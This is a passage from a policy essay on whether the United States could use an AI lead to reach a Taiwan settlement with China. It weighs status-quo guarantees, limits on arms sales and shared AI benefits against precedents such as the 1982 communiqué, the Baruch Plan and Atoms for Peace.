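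If the guarantee left a one-in-five chance of unification, it would be worth 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. If a broken promise would leave Beijing with only the 0.1, Beijing would prefer the guarantee to fighting as long as it thought Washington was at least 67% likely to keep its word. With an even chance of unification, the guarantee would be worth 0.625, and Beijing would need to be only about 38% confident. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that hope of unification can partly make up for a lack of trust.

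Washington cannot supply much of that hope. It can promise not to stand in the way of a peaceful agreement, but more than 80% of people in Taiwan reject "one country, two systems", the only arrangement Beijing has offered them. A better Chinese offer would do more to keep unification possible than any American promise. The KMT is open to joining a democratic mainland, which shows how far Beijing's offer would have to go.

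Taiwan's chip factories make even the limited American promise harder to believe. If American AI depended on them, Washington would have a strong motive to prevent unification even if Taiwan's voters wanted it. Trump told Fox News that he would like all of Taiwan's chipmakers to move to the United States and that he expected the country to have 40–50% of the world's chip business by the end of his term. A move on that scale would make the promise more believable by weakening that motive, but it would also make the American threat to intervene less believable, because Washington would have less reason to defend the island.

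Beijing could probably accept a guarantee as a truce, as long as neither side called it a final settlement. It would be less likely to accept one that required Beijing to say unification might never happen.

### Beijing's promise not to use force

In return, Beijing would have to promise not to attack, but it "has never renounced the use of force" (Michigan Public, *China's leader warns Trump*, 2026).

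The Anti-Secession Law, which China passed in March 2005, makes it very difficult for Beijing to give an unconditional promise. Under Article 8, the state "shall" use "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major events occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted. China's government and its Central Military Commission decide whether any of these conditions has been met and need only report to the legislature afterwards.

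A conditional promise would fit the law. Beijing could say that it would not use force while Taiwan refrained from declaring independence and peaceful unification remained possible. But the condition about peaceful unification would make the promise easy to abandon. After 20 years of truce and no movement towards unification, a Chinese leader could announce that peaceful unification was no longer possible. A guarantee that froze the status quo too firmly might even serve as evidence for that claim.

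Beijing has sometimes shown restraint after an American concession. For two decades China had shelled Kinmen, a group of islands held by Taipei just off the Chinese coast. It stopped on 1 January 1979, the day the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing. This was a real change in conduct, but China gave up little by stopping and still threatened Taiwan itself.

Hong Kong is a more worrying precedent. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration, a 1984 treaty, China promised that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy and keep its way of life for 50 years after 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the declaration was a historical document with no practical significance. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and the next year it rewrote the election rules so that only candidates it considered patriots could stand.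 Britain declared China in breach of the treaty. Beijing says that it restored order after the violent protests of 2019 and that "one country, two systems" continues.

The promise weakened as China came to need Hong Kong less. The city's economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3% in 2020. China would face a similar commitment problem with a dominant United States, except that in Hong Kong's case China was the side growing stronger.

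China could tighten its control over Hong Kong without a war because it already had sovereignty and troops there. Taking Taiwan would require a war, so Hong Kong does not prove that Beijing would break a promise not to invade. It is stronger evidence of what Taiwan could expect after unification, and people in Taiwan see it that way. This makes peaceful unification, which Beijing wants to keep possible, much less likely.

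If the American lead faded, Washington would be the one relying on a rising China's goodwill. Trump seems to expect something similar on a smaller scale. He told Fox News that he did not think China would act while he was president, but "when I'm not here, I think they might".

China's promise would be easiest to believe while the American lead lasted, when Taiwan needed it least. Afterwards the island would depend heavily on its own defences, so Taipei would have good reason to object if Washington agreed to sell it fewer weapons in exchange for the guarantee.

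## What would a limit on arms sales to Taiwan be worth?

In a 1982 joint communiqué, Washington promised Beijing that it would restrain its arms sales to Taiwan. Ten years later it agreed to sell the island 150 fighter aircraft. Any arms limit in an AI settlement is a reconstruction, and the 1982 promise is the nearest thing to a model.

### What Washington promised in 1982

When the United States and China established relations in 1979, they left US arms sales to Taiwan unsettled. By 1982 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, wanted Washington to agree to end them "within a certain period of time". The Reagan administration refused to set a date but offered to limit how many weapons it sold and how advanced they were.

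In the *Joint Communique of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China* (1982), released on 17 August, the United States stated that it did not seek "a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan". It said its sales would not exceed the level of the years since 1979 "either in qualitative or in quantitative terms", and that it intended to reduce them gradually, leading to "a final resolution". Beijing described peaceful reunification as its "fundamental policy". Only the opening words of the American pledge, "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides", connect it to China's peaceful intentions.

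The limits were loose. The communiqué sets no figure for the ceiling and does not define quality. In a July cable that the American Institute in Taiwan has since published, Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, had told the American representative in Taipei to inform Taiwan's president that the ceiling "would allow for a higher level of arms sales" than in the previous 18 months. The representative was also to say that Washington would watch China's military production and deployments instead of relying on Beijing's word, and that the understanding would no longer be valid if China became more hostile.

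Reagan put the condition more strongly in *Arms Sales to Taiwan* (1982), a memorandum to his secretaries of state and defence dated the same day as the communiqué. He wrote that American willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. He added a second condition that was much harder on Beijing, that the United States would maintain Taiwan's defence capability relative to China's. If China kept the peace but bought better aircraft, Taiwan would be entitled to better aircraft too, so sales could hardly decline while China was modernising its forces. The US government released the full memorandum only in September 2019, according to the Global Taiwan Institute.

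In the Six Assurances, Washington told Taipei that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing about them beforehand, to mediate, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act or to change its position on sovereignty, and that it would not press Taiwan to negotiate. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares three official versions and finds that their verb tenses differ. In all three, the assurances about an end date and prior consultation describe only what Washington had agreed to so far. A later president could therefore set an end date without contradicting them, although Taipei would certainly call that a betrayal.

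### Did the F-16 sale break the promise?

Beijing tested American restraint before the communiqué was issued by asking Washington to delay notifying Congress about further production of F-5E fighters for Taiwan. In a memo of 15 August, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Chinese Communique, August 1982 (3 of 3)* (2020), Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan that a delay might be technically feasible but that considerations in Washington ruled it out. Talking points in the same folder say that China wanted an end date for the sales and wanted the arms question separated from any American insistence on a peaceful settlement, and claim that "we have prevailed on both points".

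For the next decade Washington refused to sell Taiwan its most advanced fighters, though it helped the island develop one of its own. On 2 September 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced at the General Dynamics factory in Fort Worth, Texas, that he would sell Taiwan 150 F-16s. He said the decision "does not change the commitment" to the three communiqués, according to the USC US-China Institute's *Bush Announces Sale of F-16 Aircraft to Taiwan, 1992* (1992). Beijing summoned the American ambassador and threatened to withdraw from international arms control talks, The Independent reported at the time. Taiwan Today (1992) called the result perhaps the greatest rift between the two countries in decades.

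Beijing's case that Washington broke its word is fairly simple. The F-16 was a far better aircraft than the F-5E, and 150 was a large order. China still declared peaceful reunification to be its policy, which met the only condition in the text, and it had never agreed to Reagan's second condition. The sale also looked politically motivated. Bush announced it two months before a presidential election, to the workers who would build the planes, and *National Security Decision-Making and Electoral Politics* (1995) treats it as a case study of how elections influence security decisions.

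American officials denied any breach. In their press guidance (George Bush Library, 1992), they said the communiqué was important for peace and stability "through mutual restraint" and that F-16s configured for defence were consistent with it. China had recently begun buying advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia, and under Reagan's memorandum the United States owed Taiwan something to match them. On this reading, the promise was conditional from the start, and Beijing knew during the negotiations that Washington insisted on linking it to peace.

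Both readings are partly right. Washington attached a condition in public, but it concerned China's peaceful policy. The condition that best justified the F-16 sale concerned the military balance and was in a private memorandum. The sale is very hard to reconcile with the published limit on the quality of arms. Beijing has been able to read the memorandum, which Reagan gave his officials on the day of the communiqué, since 2019. It would be foolish to accept another limit without asking what private instructions the next president would attach to it.

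### The packages of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Trump approved a record $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan. In January 2026 Congress informally cleared a second package, worth about $14 billion. The White House then had only to send the formal notification, but did not. The second package includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a 360-degree radar, all for Taiwan's T-Dome air defence network, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026).

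At the Beijing summit in May, Xi warned Trump about Taiwan, and Trump said afterwards that he had not decided on the US$14 billion arms sale, which he called a "very good negotiating chip". A week later Taipei said that Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*, 2026). In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that the package was under review and that "paused" was the wrong word (Taipei Times, *Taiwan arms sale under review, not 'paused'*, 2026). In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, expected Trump to send it to Congress soon (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026).

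There was another summit in September and no notification. David Perdue, the American ambassador in Beijing, then told Fox News that Trump had been presenting the Taiwan sales to Xi as ordinary business, since the United States sells arms all over the world. "He actually asked President Xi, would he like to buy some, at one point," Perdue said, according to *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (Finley, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman would not confirm the story and said that China builds up its defences according to its own needs.

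Analysts had suggested that Washington might wait because the two leaders were due to meet twice more in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026). In October an American official said the chances of splitting the package into smaller pieces "have gone way up". Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said he had not heard this (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be…*, 2026). The package was still stalled in mid-November, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and no notification had been reported by early December. One more meeting was expected before the end of the year.

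Beijing may not have caused the delay. The administration attributes it to the need for munitions in the war with Iran. Kuo Yu-jen, a defence specialist in Taiwan quoted by ABC News, thinks manufacturers cannot make some of the already approved missiles fast enough. But a missile shortage would explain slow deliveries better than a missing notification, which is paperwork. Trump has also said that he discussed the sales with Xi "in great detail".

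Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026), argue that Beijing takes the hold on US arms as proof that it has a say in when Washington sells them. They expect Beijing to be angrier the longer Washington waits to lift the hold, and they recommend starting soon with a small batch. Some observers quoted in The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) think Trump would be miscalculating if he tried to use the arms package to pressure Beijing further.

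It is hard to see what Washington has received in return. The trade truce has survived, but China has not eased its pressure on Taiwan. If Washington was testing whether holding back arms would lead to restraint in the Taiwan Strait, the early results are poor, though nobody publicly asked Beijing for anything specific.

### Four ways to write a limit

A future agreement could be more exact than the communiqué of 1982 or the hold of 2026. The table compares four possible designs.

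| Design | How each side could check compliance | How quickly it could be reversed | Effect on Taiwan's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap by value | Washington publishes the estimated price of major sales, but not every software update or small order | At once on paper, but new weapons take years to arrive | Moderate, and smaller if Taiwan buys cheap weapons |
| Ban on named weapons | Easy for aircraft and ships, hard for missiles and software | At once on paper, but slowly for large items | Depends on the weapon; losing air defences would hurt most |
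| Pause in new sales | Beijing can see that no notifications are going to Congress | In a day | Small at first, then growing every year |
| Limit tied to China's deployments | Satellites can count ships and launchers opposite Taiwan | China could move mobile launchers back in days | Could be positive if the Chinese forces really leave |

A **cap by value** would supply the number missing in 1982, but the two sides would have to agree on what to count. At 3% annual inflation, a cap fixed in dollars would lose about 45% of its buying power over 20 years, which would suit Beijing but not Taipei. The cap would also have to cover a whole year's sales, or Washington could split a large package into smaller ones that each stayed under it. AI makes price an even worse measure of military strength. A few hundred million dollars' worth of well-guided drones might threaten an invasion fleet more than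 several billion dollars' worth of fighters, and a software update could improve weapons that Taiwan already owned.

The restrictions on advanced aircraft before 1992 were a **ban on named weapons** in practice, though not in the communiqué. They lasted a decade, which is quite good for a promise of this kind. But American engineers were helping Taiwan build a fighter during those years, so a new ban would have to cover technology as well as finished weapons. Slow deliveries would give Beijing some protection, because it would have years of warning if a president abandoned a ban on aircraft. Taiwan received the first two of its long-delayed F-16Vs, a newer model, in October 2026, seven years after Washington approved the sale. "Acquiring weapons is not like ordering at a drive-through," the Taiwanese military analyst Su Tzu-yun told AFP in a report carried by eNCA. The same delay is dangerous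 for Taiwan, because it could not make up for the missing aircraft in a crisis.

A **pause** requires the least of Washington, which may be why it keeps happening. Glaser and Munk count three earlier pauses, in 2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15. All of them ended, so Beijing has little reason to treat another as permanent. A pause would not disarm Taiwan quickly, because Taiwan is still waiting for almost $30 billion of American weapons it has already ordered. A pause without a stated reason is also a poor signal, because Beijing cannot tell whether Trump is making a concession, saving missiles for use against Iran or holding the sale back as leverage.

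A **limit tied to deployments** is closest to what Washington thought it was doing in 1982, when Eagleburger promised to monitor Chinese forces. It is the only one of the four that would require Beijing to take a visible action. *Threading the Needle*, a study by Kok and Firestein for the EastWest Institute, proposed actions by both the United States and China on arms sales, and a former Chinese ambassador welcomed it as a contribution to trust. Beijing normally refuses to link its deployments to arms sales because it regards both the deployments and Taiwan as domestic matters. But in October 2002 China's leader, Jiang Zemin, reportedly offered President George W. Bush a deal in which China would freeze or reduce its missiles facing Taiwan if the United States restrained its arms sales. Bush did not take up the offer.

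China could reverse its concessions much faster than Taiwan could make up for lost arms sales. China could move missile launchers inland and return them within a week, while Taiwan would wait years for the air defences it had given up. A sensible agreement would therefore require China to dismantle things that are slow to replace, such as landing ships or permanent missile bases. It would also need a clear rule on what would happen if China's forces grew elsewhere. Without one, a later US administration could cite any Chinese build-up as grounds for resuming sales, and a China falling behind in AI would have strong reason to build up.

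Any limit that Washington negotiated with Beijing would strain the assurance about prior consultation. Glaser and Munk think Trump's conversations with Xi already go against its spirit. A pending bill would let Congress review such negotiations and any pause in sales.

### Does American dominance make the concession worthless?

If AI made American forces capable of sinking an invasion fleet by themselves, Taiwan's own missiles and aircraft would add little to its defence. Washington would therefore lose little if it stopped selling them, but Beijing would also gain little. This is an inference from the bargaining model, and none of the advocates of a US lead makes this argument.

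In the earlier worked example, China's later chance of winning was 0.3, and it had to be about 0.42 before waiting was better than fighting. An arms limit would therefore have to raise that chance by about 12 percentage points. If American forces were going to do nearly all the fighting, having fewer Patriots on Taiwan might raise it by only one point. Waiting would then be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.31 − 0.2) = 0.199 to Beijing, up from 0.19 but still less than the 0.3 that fighting now is worth.

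That calculation assumes the United States would fight, which strategic ambiguity leaves open. Suppose instead that Beijing sees an even chance that the Americans will stay out. It expects a 0.55 chance of beating Taiwan if Taiwan fights alone and a 0.05 chance of beating both, which averages 0.3 as before. If an arms limit raised those figures to 0.75 and 0.06, the average would be about 0.405 and waiting would be worth about 0.28. That is nearly enough to keep the peace, but almost all of the improvement comes from the case in which Taiwan fights alone. On these invented figures, the limit reassures Beijing mostly by leaving Taiwan exposed if the Americans do not come, so it could harm Taiwan greatly even if it does little harm to the United States.

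Even if American forces came, Taiwan would have to hold out until they arrived. If the American lead later faded, the island would need the weapons it had not bought.

### The political meaning of the sales

Because Beijing's objection to the sales is about sovereignty, it would presumably object even to a shipment of obsolete rifles. Wang Ting-yu, a senior DPP lawmaker, also described the value of the stalled package in political terms, saying the sale would be a warning to Beijing that if it attacked, it would not be facing "Taiwan alone". If each sale signals American support, ending the sales would still send Beijing a signal after the weapons had lost their military importance. That signal might be stronger, because Beijing could not suspect a dominant United States of stopping out of weakness.

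This seems right but incomplete, because a dominant country has other ways to show support. It could station more of its own drones and ships near Taiwan while selling the island nothing, and Beijing would probably regard that as worse than the Patriots. An end to sales would reassure Beijing only if Washington did not replace the weapons with American forces. Washington could also ask for more in return if it treated the sales as political. Trump cannot easily tell Xi that selling arms to Taiwan is routine commerce and then ask for a large concession in exchange for stopping.

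If Taiwan relied entirely on American forces, its leaders would have to listen when Washington told them not to declare independence. Beijing might then put more trust in an American promise to prevent it. But Beijing would be relying entirely on Washington, Taiwan could no longer deter an attack by itself, and Taiwan's voters would have had no say in the arrangement.

The value of a limit on arms sales depends more on when it is offered than on how it is designed. It is worth most to Beijing now, while Taiwan's weapons still matter militarily, and advocates who want to bargain after the United States has won would be offering it when it was worth least. Trump is already using it to secure good relations and a trade truce. Each month without a new sale also makes a limit harder to trade later, because Beijing gets used to having one without giving anything in return.

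## What could shared benefits from AI add to a Taiwan settlement?

As American power grew, a limit on arms sales would become less valuable to Beijing, but a share in the benefits of AI should become more valuable. Washington could also grant that share without weakening Taiwan's defences. The link between shared AI benefits and Taiwan is inferred, except in Corr's version of Amodei's offer.

### What could Washington share?

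Much depends on whether Washington could take a benefit back, and on how much it would add to China's own power.

| Benefit | Example | Could Washington withdraw it? | Effect on China's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished goods | A cancer drug designed with American AI | Not once Chinese factories can make it | Small |
| Access to models run in the United States | Chinese hospitals rent a model for diagnosis | Within minutes | Limited, if the developer blocks military uses |
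| Chips | A Chinese company buys 10,000 H200s | Not the chips already delivered, but any replacements | Large |
| Model weights | China receives a copy of a leading American model | No | Very large at first, then smaller as the model ages |
| Shares in AI companies | A Chinese state fund buys 10% of an American developer | Yes, by freezing the shares or forcing a sale | Small, though the income could pay for anything |

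Washington could readily agree to rent China access to American AI because it could easily end that access. If Chinese hospitals came to rely on an American model, Washington could switch it off during a dispute over Taiwan, so Chinese officials would have to count that reliance as a new weakness. Beijing would therefore need to trust Washington before accepting access that was meant to build trust.

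The United States could not take back a model's weights once China had a copy, so Beijing would not have to trust Washington after receiving them. But Chinese engineers could remove the safeguards and use the model to search American networks for flaws and help build a better model. With the American lead averaging seven months, an older American model would give China little it could not already build, and a newer one would shorten the lead. If the lead were three years, Washington could hand over a two-year-old model that was still a year ahead of anything in China, but doing so would cut the lead to two years.

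Chips fall somewhere in between. An H200 delivered to Shanghai stays there. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that when Washington tightened its rules in May 2026, it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, and the buyer would then need new permission to replace them.

Medicines come closest to escaping the dilemma, because China could keep making a new cancer drug whatever Washington did later, and the drug would add almost nothing to its armed forces. But China would still depend on American goodwill for the next drug. It might also be able to buy or copy the drugs without a settlement, in which case offering them would give Washington little leverage.

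In the earlier worked example, fighting now was worth 0.3 to Beijing and waiting was worth 0.19. Benefits worth 0.11, about a ninth of everything at stake over Taiwan, would close that gap if Beijing were certain to receive them. If Beijing saw an even chance that Washington would cut off the benefits before they were worth anything, they would have to be worth 0.22. Chips or model weights could also help by making China stronger. If they raised China's later chance of winning a war from 0.3 to about 0.42, Beijing would no longer have a reason to fight early, but Washington would have reversed more than half of the shift in power.

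Washington would have one good reason to prefer benefits it could withdraw. If China blockaded Taiwan, Washington could stop supplying the models and medicines the same day, so China would have more to lose by breaking its promise. That would help Taipei and Washington trust Beijing's promise, but it would give Beijing no more reason to trust Washington.

### The order of steps in the Baruch Plan

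In mid-1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had about half a dozen, according to Goldschmidt, a former director of the French Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June the American financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission how his country might give them up.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed that governments begin by creating an International Atomic Development Authority and agreeing on penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of the supplies. It would run every plant that could make dangerous quantities of bomb material, and its inspectors would have free access. The United States would release information as each stage required, but it would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system was working.

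The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its mines and laboratories, and give up its own route to a bomb, while the United States was still making bombs. In private, American officials were not even sure about the last step, destroying the American bombs. The US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* records Admiral Turner pointing out on 22 August that the United States had made "no definite commitment" to do so, although the public seemed to think it had. General Ridgway wanted to keep the bombs until every country had proved its good faith at every stage. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the stages would take at least five years.

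Moscow wanted the opposite order. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. The treaty would also have required destroying existing stocks, which only the United States had. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

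A fairer order might not have saved it. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned the programme, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about two years before Groves's five-year minimum was up.

Baruch at least promised that the American monopoly would end. Under Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's proposals, China would stop competing and the United States would stay ahead indefinitely. If Chinese laboratories had to halt their most advanced projects before the benefits arrived, Beijing would have to concede first, as Moscow would have under Baruch's plan, but without even a distant prospect of equality. It would be better to match each Chinese step with an American benefit of similar value that Washington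 could not take back.

### What Atoms for Peace delivered and what it spread

The United States had already lost its nuclear monopoly when President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for medicine, farming and electricity. He wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Amodei similarly argues that a lead in AI would let Washington be generous.

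The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but Washington provided most of its nuclear help through separate agreements with about 40 countries. It helped them buy research reactors, supplied enriched uranium as fuel, trained their scientists and published work it had kept secret. Hospitals gained radioactive isotopes for diagnosis and treatment, and several countries used the help to start developing nuclear power. In return, the recipients promised to use the help peacefully and accepted inspections, which grew into today's nuclear inspection system.

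Some of the nuclear knowledge shared with other countries went into bombs. Indian scientists who had trained in the United States helped build their country's nuclear programme. India made plutonium in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. Most countries that received help never built a weapon. But AI would be harder to police, because the same model might help design a drug or a cyberattack, and inspectors would have no equivalent of uranium to count.

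India also found that American supplies could stop before an agreement ran out. In 1963 Washington agreed to provide fuel for the Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law restricting nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. American deliveries ended, and France took over as supplier in 1982. The United States could stop supplying fuel, but it could not take back the knowledge it had already shared. Washington could reasonably say that India had broken faith first, and Delhi could reply that Congress had changed the terms partway through.

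### How durable has access to American chips been?

Chinese officials can also judge by the more recent record of US controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut off exports of high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. It broadened the rules a year later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, so American companies had to apply for licences or sell China slower chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as they kept back the best ones. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025. The administration agreed to let sales resume in July and asked for 15% of the revenue in August.

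Trump's decision that December to allow the much more powerful H200 seemed to offer more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which put the decision into effect, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay orders from American customers, and they could ship China at most half as many of each chip as they had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips first, and Washington could still refuse a licence to an exporter that met every condition.

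Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026 but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not say why, so the decision may have come from Washington, Beijing or Nvidia itself.

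Meanwhile, Washington was closing other routes. In May 2025 it had announced that it would not enforce a global chip rule from the last days of the Biden administration, which left Chinese companies able to buy chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Washington took a year to close that gap. On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centres abroad to identify users from China and several other countries (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

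Washington changed the terms at least seven times in about four years, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. Some changes were only the updates that such a fast-improving technology requires, but others had little to do with technology. Reuters notes that the H200 decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week before the company announced the halt. A settlement on Taiwan would have to survive many changes of personnel.

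### Would China want to depend on American AI?

Beijing has responded to the controls by trying to rely less on American chips. In September 2023, Huawei was selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor. American rules had aimed to hold Chinese chipmakers at about 14 nanometres, which is less advanced, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In 2025, after Washington let sales of the H20 chip resume, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 too, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

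The $2.4 billion in sales suggests that Chinese companies were more eager to buy American chips than Sacks thought. A company wants the best chip it can get this year. The government also has to consider whether buying American chips would take customers from Huawei, and what would happen if Washington cut off the supply during a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing might therefore accept American chips for a few years while it develops its own. That would give Washington some influence, but not for the decades a settlement would need.

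Beijing would probably concede more in exchange for help becoming technologically self-sufficient, such as advanced chipmaking equipment, than for permission to keep buying from the United States. But advocates of a US lead want to withhold that help. CNAS goes further and recommends that Washington ensure American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development at all, which would rule out most of the offers in the table, though not medicines and perhaps not shares.

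An offer of access to American AI would be most useful when that AI was clearly better than China's but China could manage without it. If China's drive for self-sufficiency succeeds, access will be worth little by the time Washington offers it. If the drive fails, China will need access badly and will have even more reason to fear losing it.

### Could Beijing own part of the lead?

Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting foreigners own shares in the companies that build AGI. In one version, a single American corporation would lead the work and sell shares around the world. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could buy shares, with each country limited to perhaps 20%. Bostrom does not discuss Taiwan, so including such a stake in a settlement would extend his proposal.

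He relies on property law because it is older and better tested than any institution that governments might invent for AGI. Washington would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Wealthy and powerful Americans would also own shares, so they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. The company could also put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could take them if Washington broke its promise.

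His boldest safeguard is a shared off switch. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signals to the company's data centres in the United States, which would run only while enough signals arrived. No country could stop the work alone, though two-thirds of them together might be able to. To stop it, China would need allies among the key holders, many of whom would presumably be friends of the United States.

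A share of a company's profits need not bring an equal share of control. Bostrom gives the example of ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000. Suppose a company issued 100 million ordinary shares and 1 million founders' shares, and China bought 20 million of the ordinary ones. China would receive almost 20% of the profits but cast less than 2% of the votes. Its small share of the votes would make the arrangement easy for Washington to accept but disappointing to Beijing.

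Shares would not stop China from racing to build its own AI. The Soviet Union and its allies built their own satellite network, Intersputnik, even though the American-led Intelsat let member countries own shares and vote. Bostrom concedes that shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals abandon their own projects, and that a shareholder would still be in a weak position if Washington restricted exports of the most capable systems. He expects only that a stake might make rivals race less urgently, or help persuade them to step back if the danger of losing control of AI became overwhelming.

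The protection would also be weakest in a crisis over Taiwan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Beijing would expect its shares to be frozen too if it attacked the island, and might fear this in a lesser dispute. Shares are still harder to take away than rented access, because seizing them would frighten other foreign investors. That makes them a somewhat better assurance, but they would send a large income to a rival government.

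### Can economic gains buy a claim of sovereignty?

All of this assumes that Beijing would accept compensation for concessions on Taiwan. Governments can usually offset a loss on one issue with gains on another, as Fearon argued. Some have even sold territory. France sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803, and Russia sold it Alaska in 1867.

Beijing does not treat its claim to Taiwan as something to trade for other benefits. In December 2016 President-elect Trump asked why the United States should be bound by a one-China policy unless it made a deal with China on other things, including trade. China's foreign ministry replied that the one-China principle was not negotiable. Trump gave China what it wanted in February 2017, when he told Xi that he would honour the American policy.

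Fravel found that China offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, mostly over remote borderlands, but never over Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, which it regards as part of the homeland. Fearon thought that when an issue really is indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the issue. That seems true of Taiwan, because the Communist Party has told its citizens for decades that unification is a national duty. A leader who gave up Taiwan in return for cancer drugs would look like a traitor, however good the drugs were.

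Beijing has been more flexible about timing. In 1973 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that China could do without Taiwan for the time being and let it come after 100 years. Mao kept the claim but was willing to leave it unfulfilled while China gained an American partner against the Soviet Union. Shared benefits from AI could likewise give Beijing a reason to wait, as long as nobody asked it to describe them as compensation.

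Corr's version would be the hardest for Beijing to sign because it states the exchange openly. Washington could instead put the benefits in an AI agreement that did not mention Taiwan and let Beijing announce its restraint separately. Chinese leaders could defend that at home. But if China resumed its pressure on Taiwan or Washington cut off the benefits, the other side could not point to a broken condition.

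## How have promises by the stronger side fared?

A guarantee of the status quo, a limit on arms sales and a share in AI would all require Beijing to trust a stronger country to keep its word for years. Political scientists have used survey experiments and records of past threats to study whether strength makes such promises harder to believe. The United States has also made several promises to weaker rivals, some of which lasted much longer than others.

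### Why strong states often fail to get their way

Power alone has not been enough to make American threats against weaker countries work. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. Pauly thinks governments neglect the assurances that threats need to work. The US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 contain on average 13 times as many threats as assurances.

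Moving troops or recruiting allies makes a threat more credible, but makes it harder to believe that the threatening state will hold back once it gets what it wants. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma. A government that gives in may still be punished over another dispute, or because its opponent's ally or legislature wants to punish it anyway. Beijing could leave Taiwan alone, for example, and still face American sanctions over human rights. Conceding may also reveal something that invites new threats. These dangers exist even if power never shifts again, so they add to the commitment problem that Fearon described.

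*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) focuses more on the target's reputation. A state that gives in may look like an easy victim, so it has reason to resist even a demand it could otherwise accept. The stronger state could ask for less or offer something in return, but Sechser argues that its military strength makes it likely to underestimate how much compensation the target needs. His example, which Fearon also used, is Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland lost more territory than Stalin had first requested.

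*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) examined more than 200 threats and found that states succeeded more often when something limited their ability to make further challenges. A large AI lead would probably remove some of those limits on Washington.

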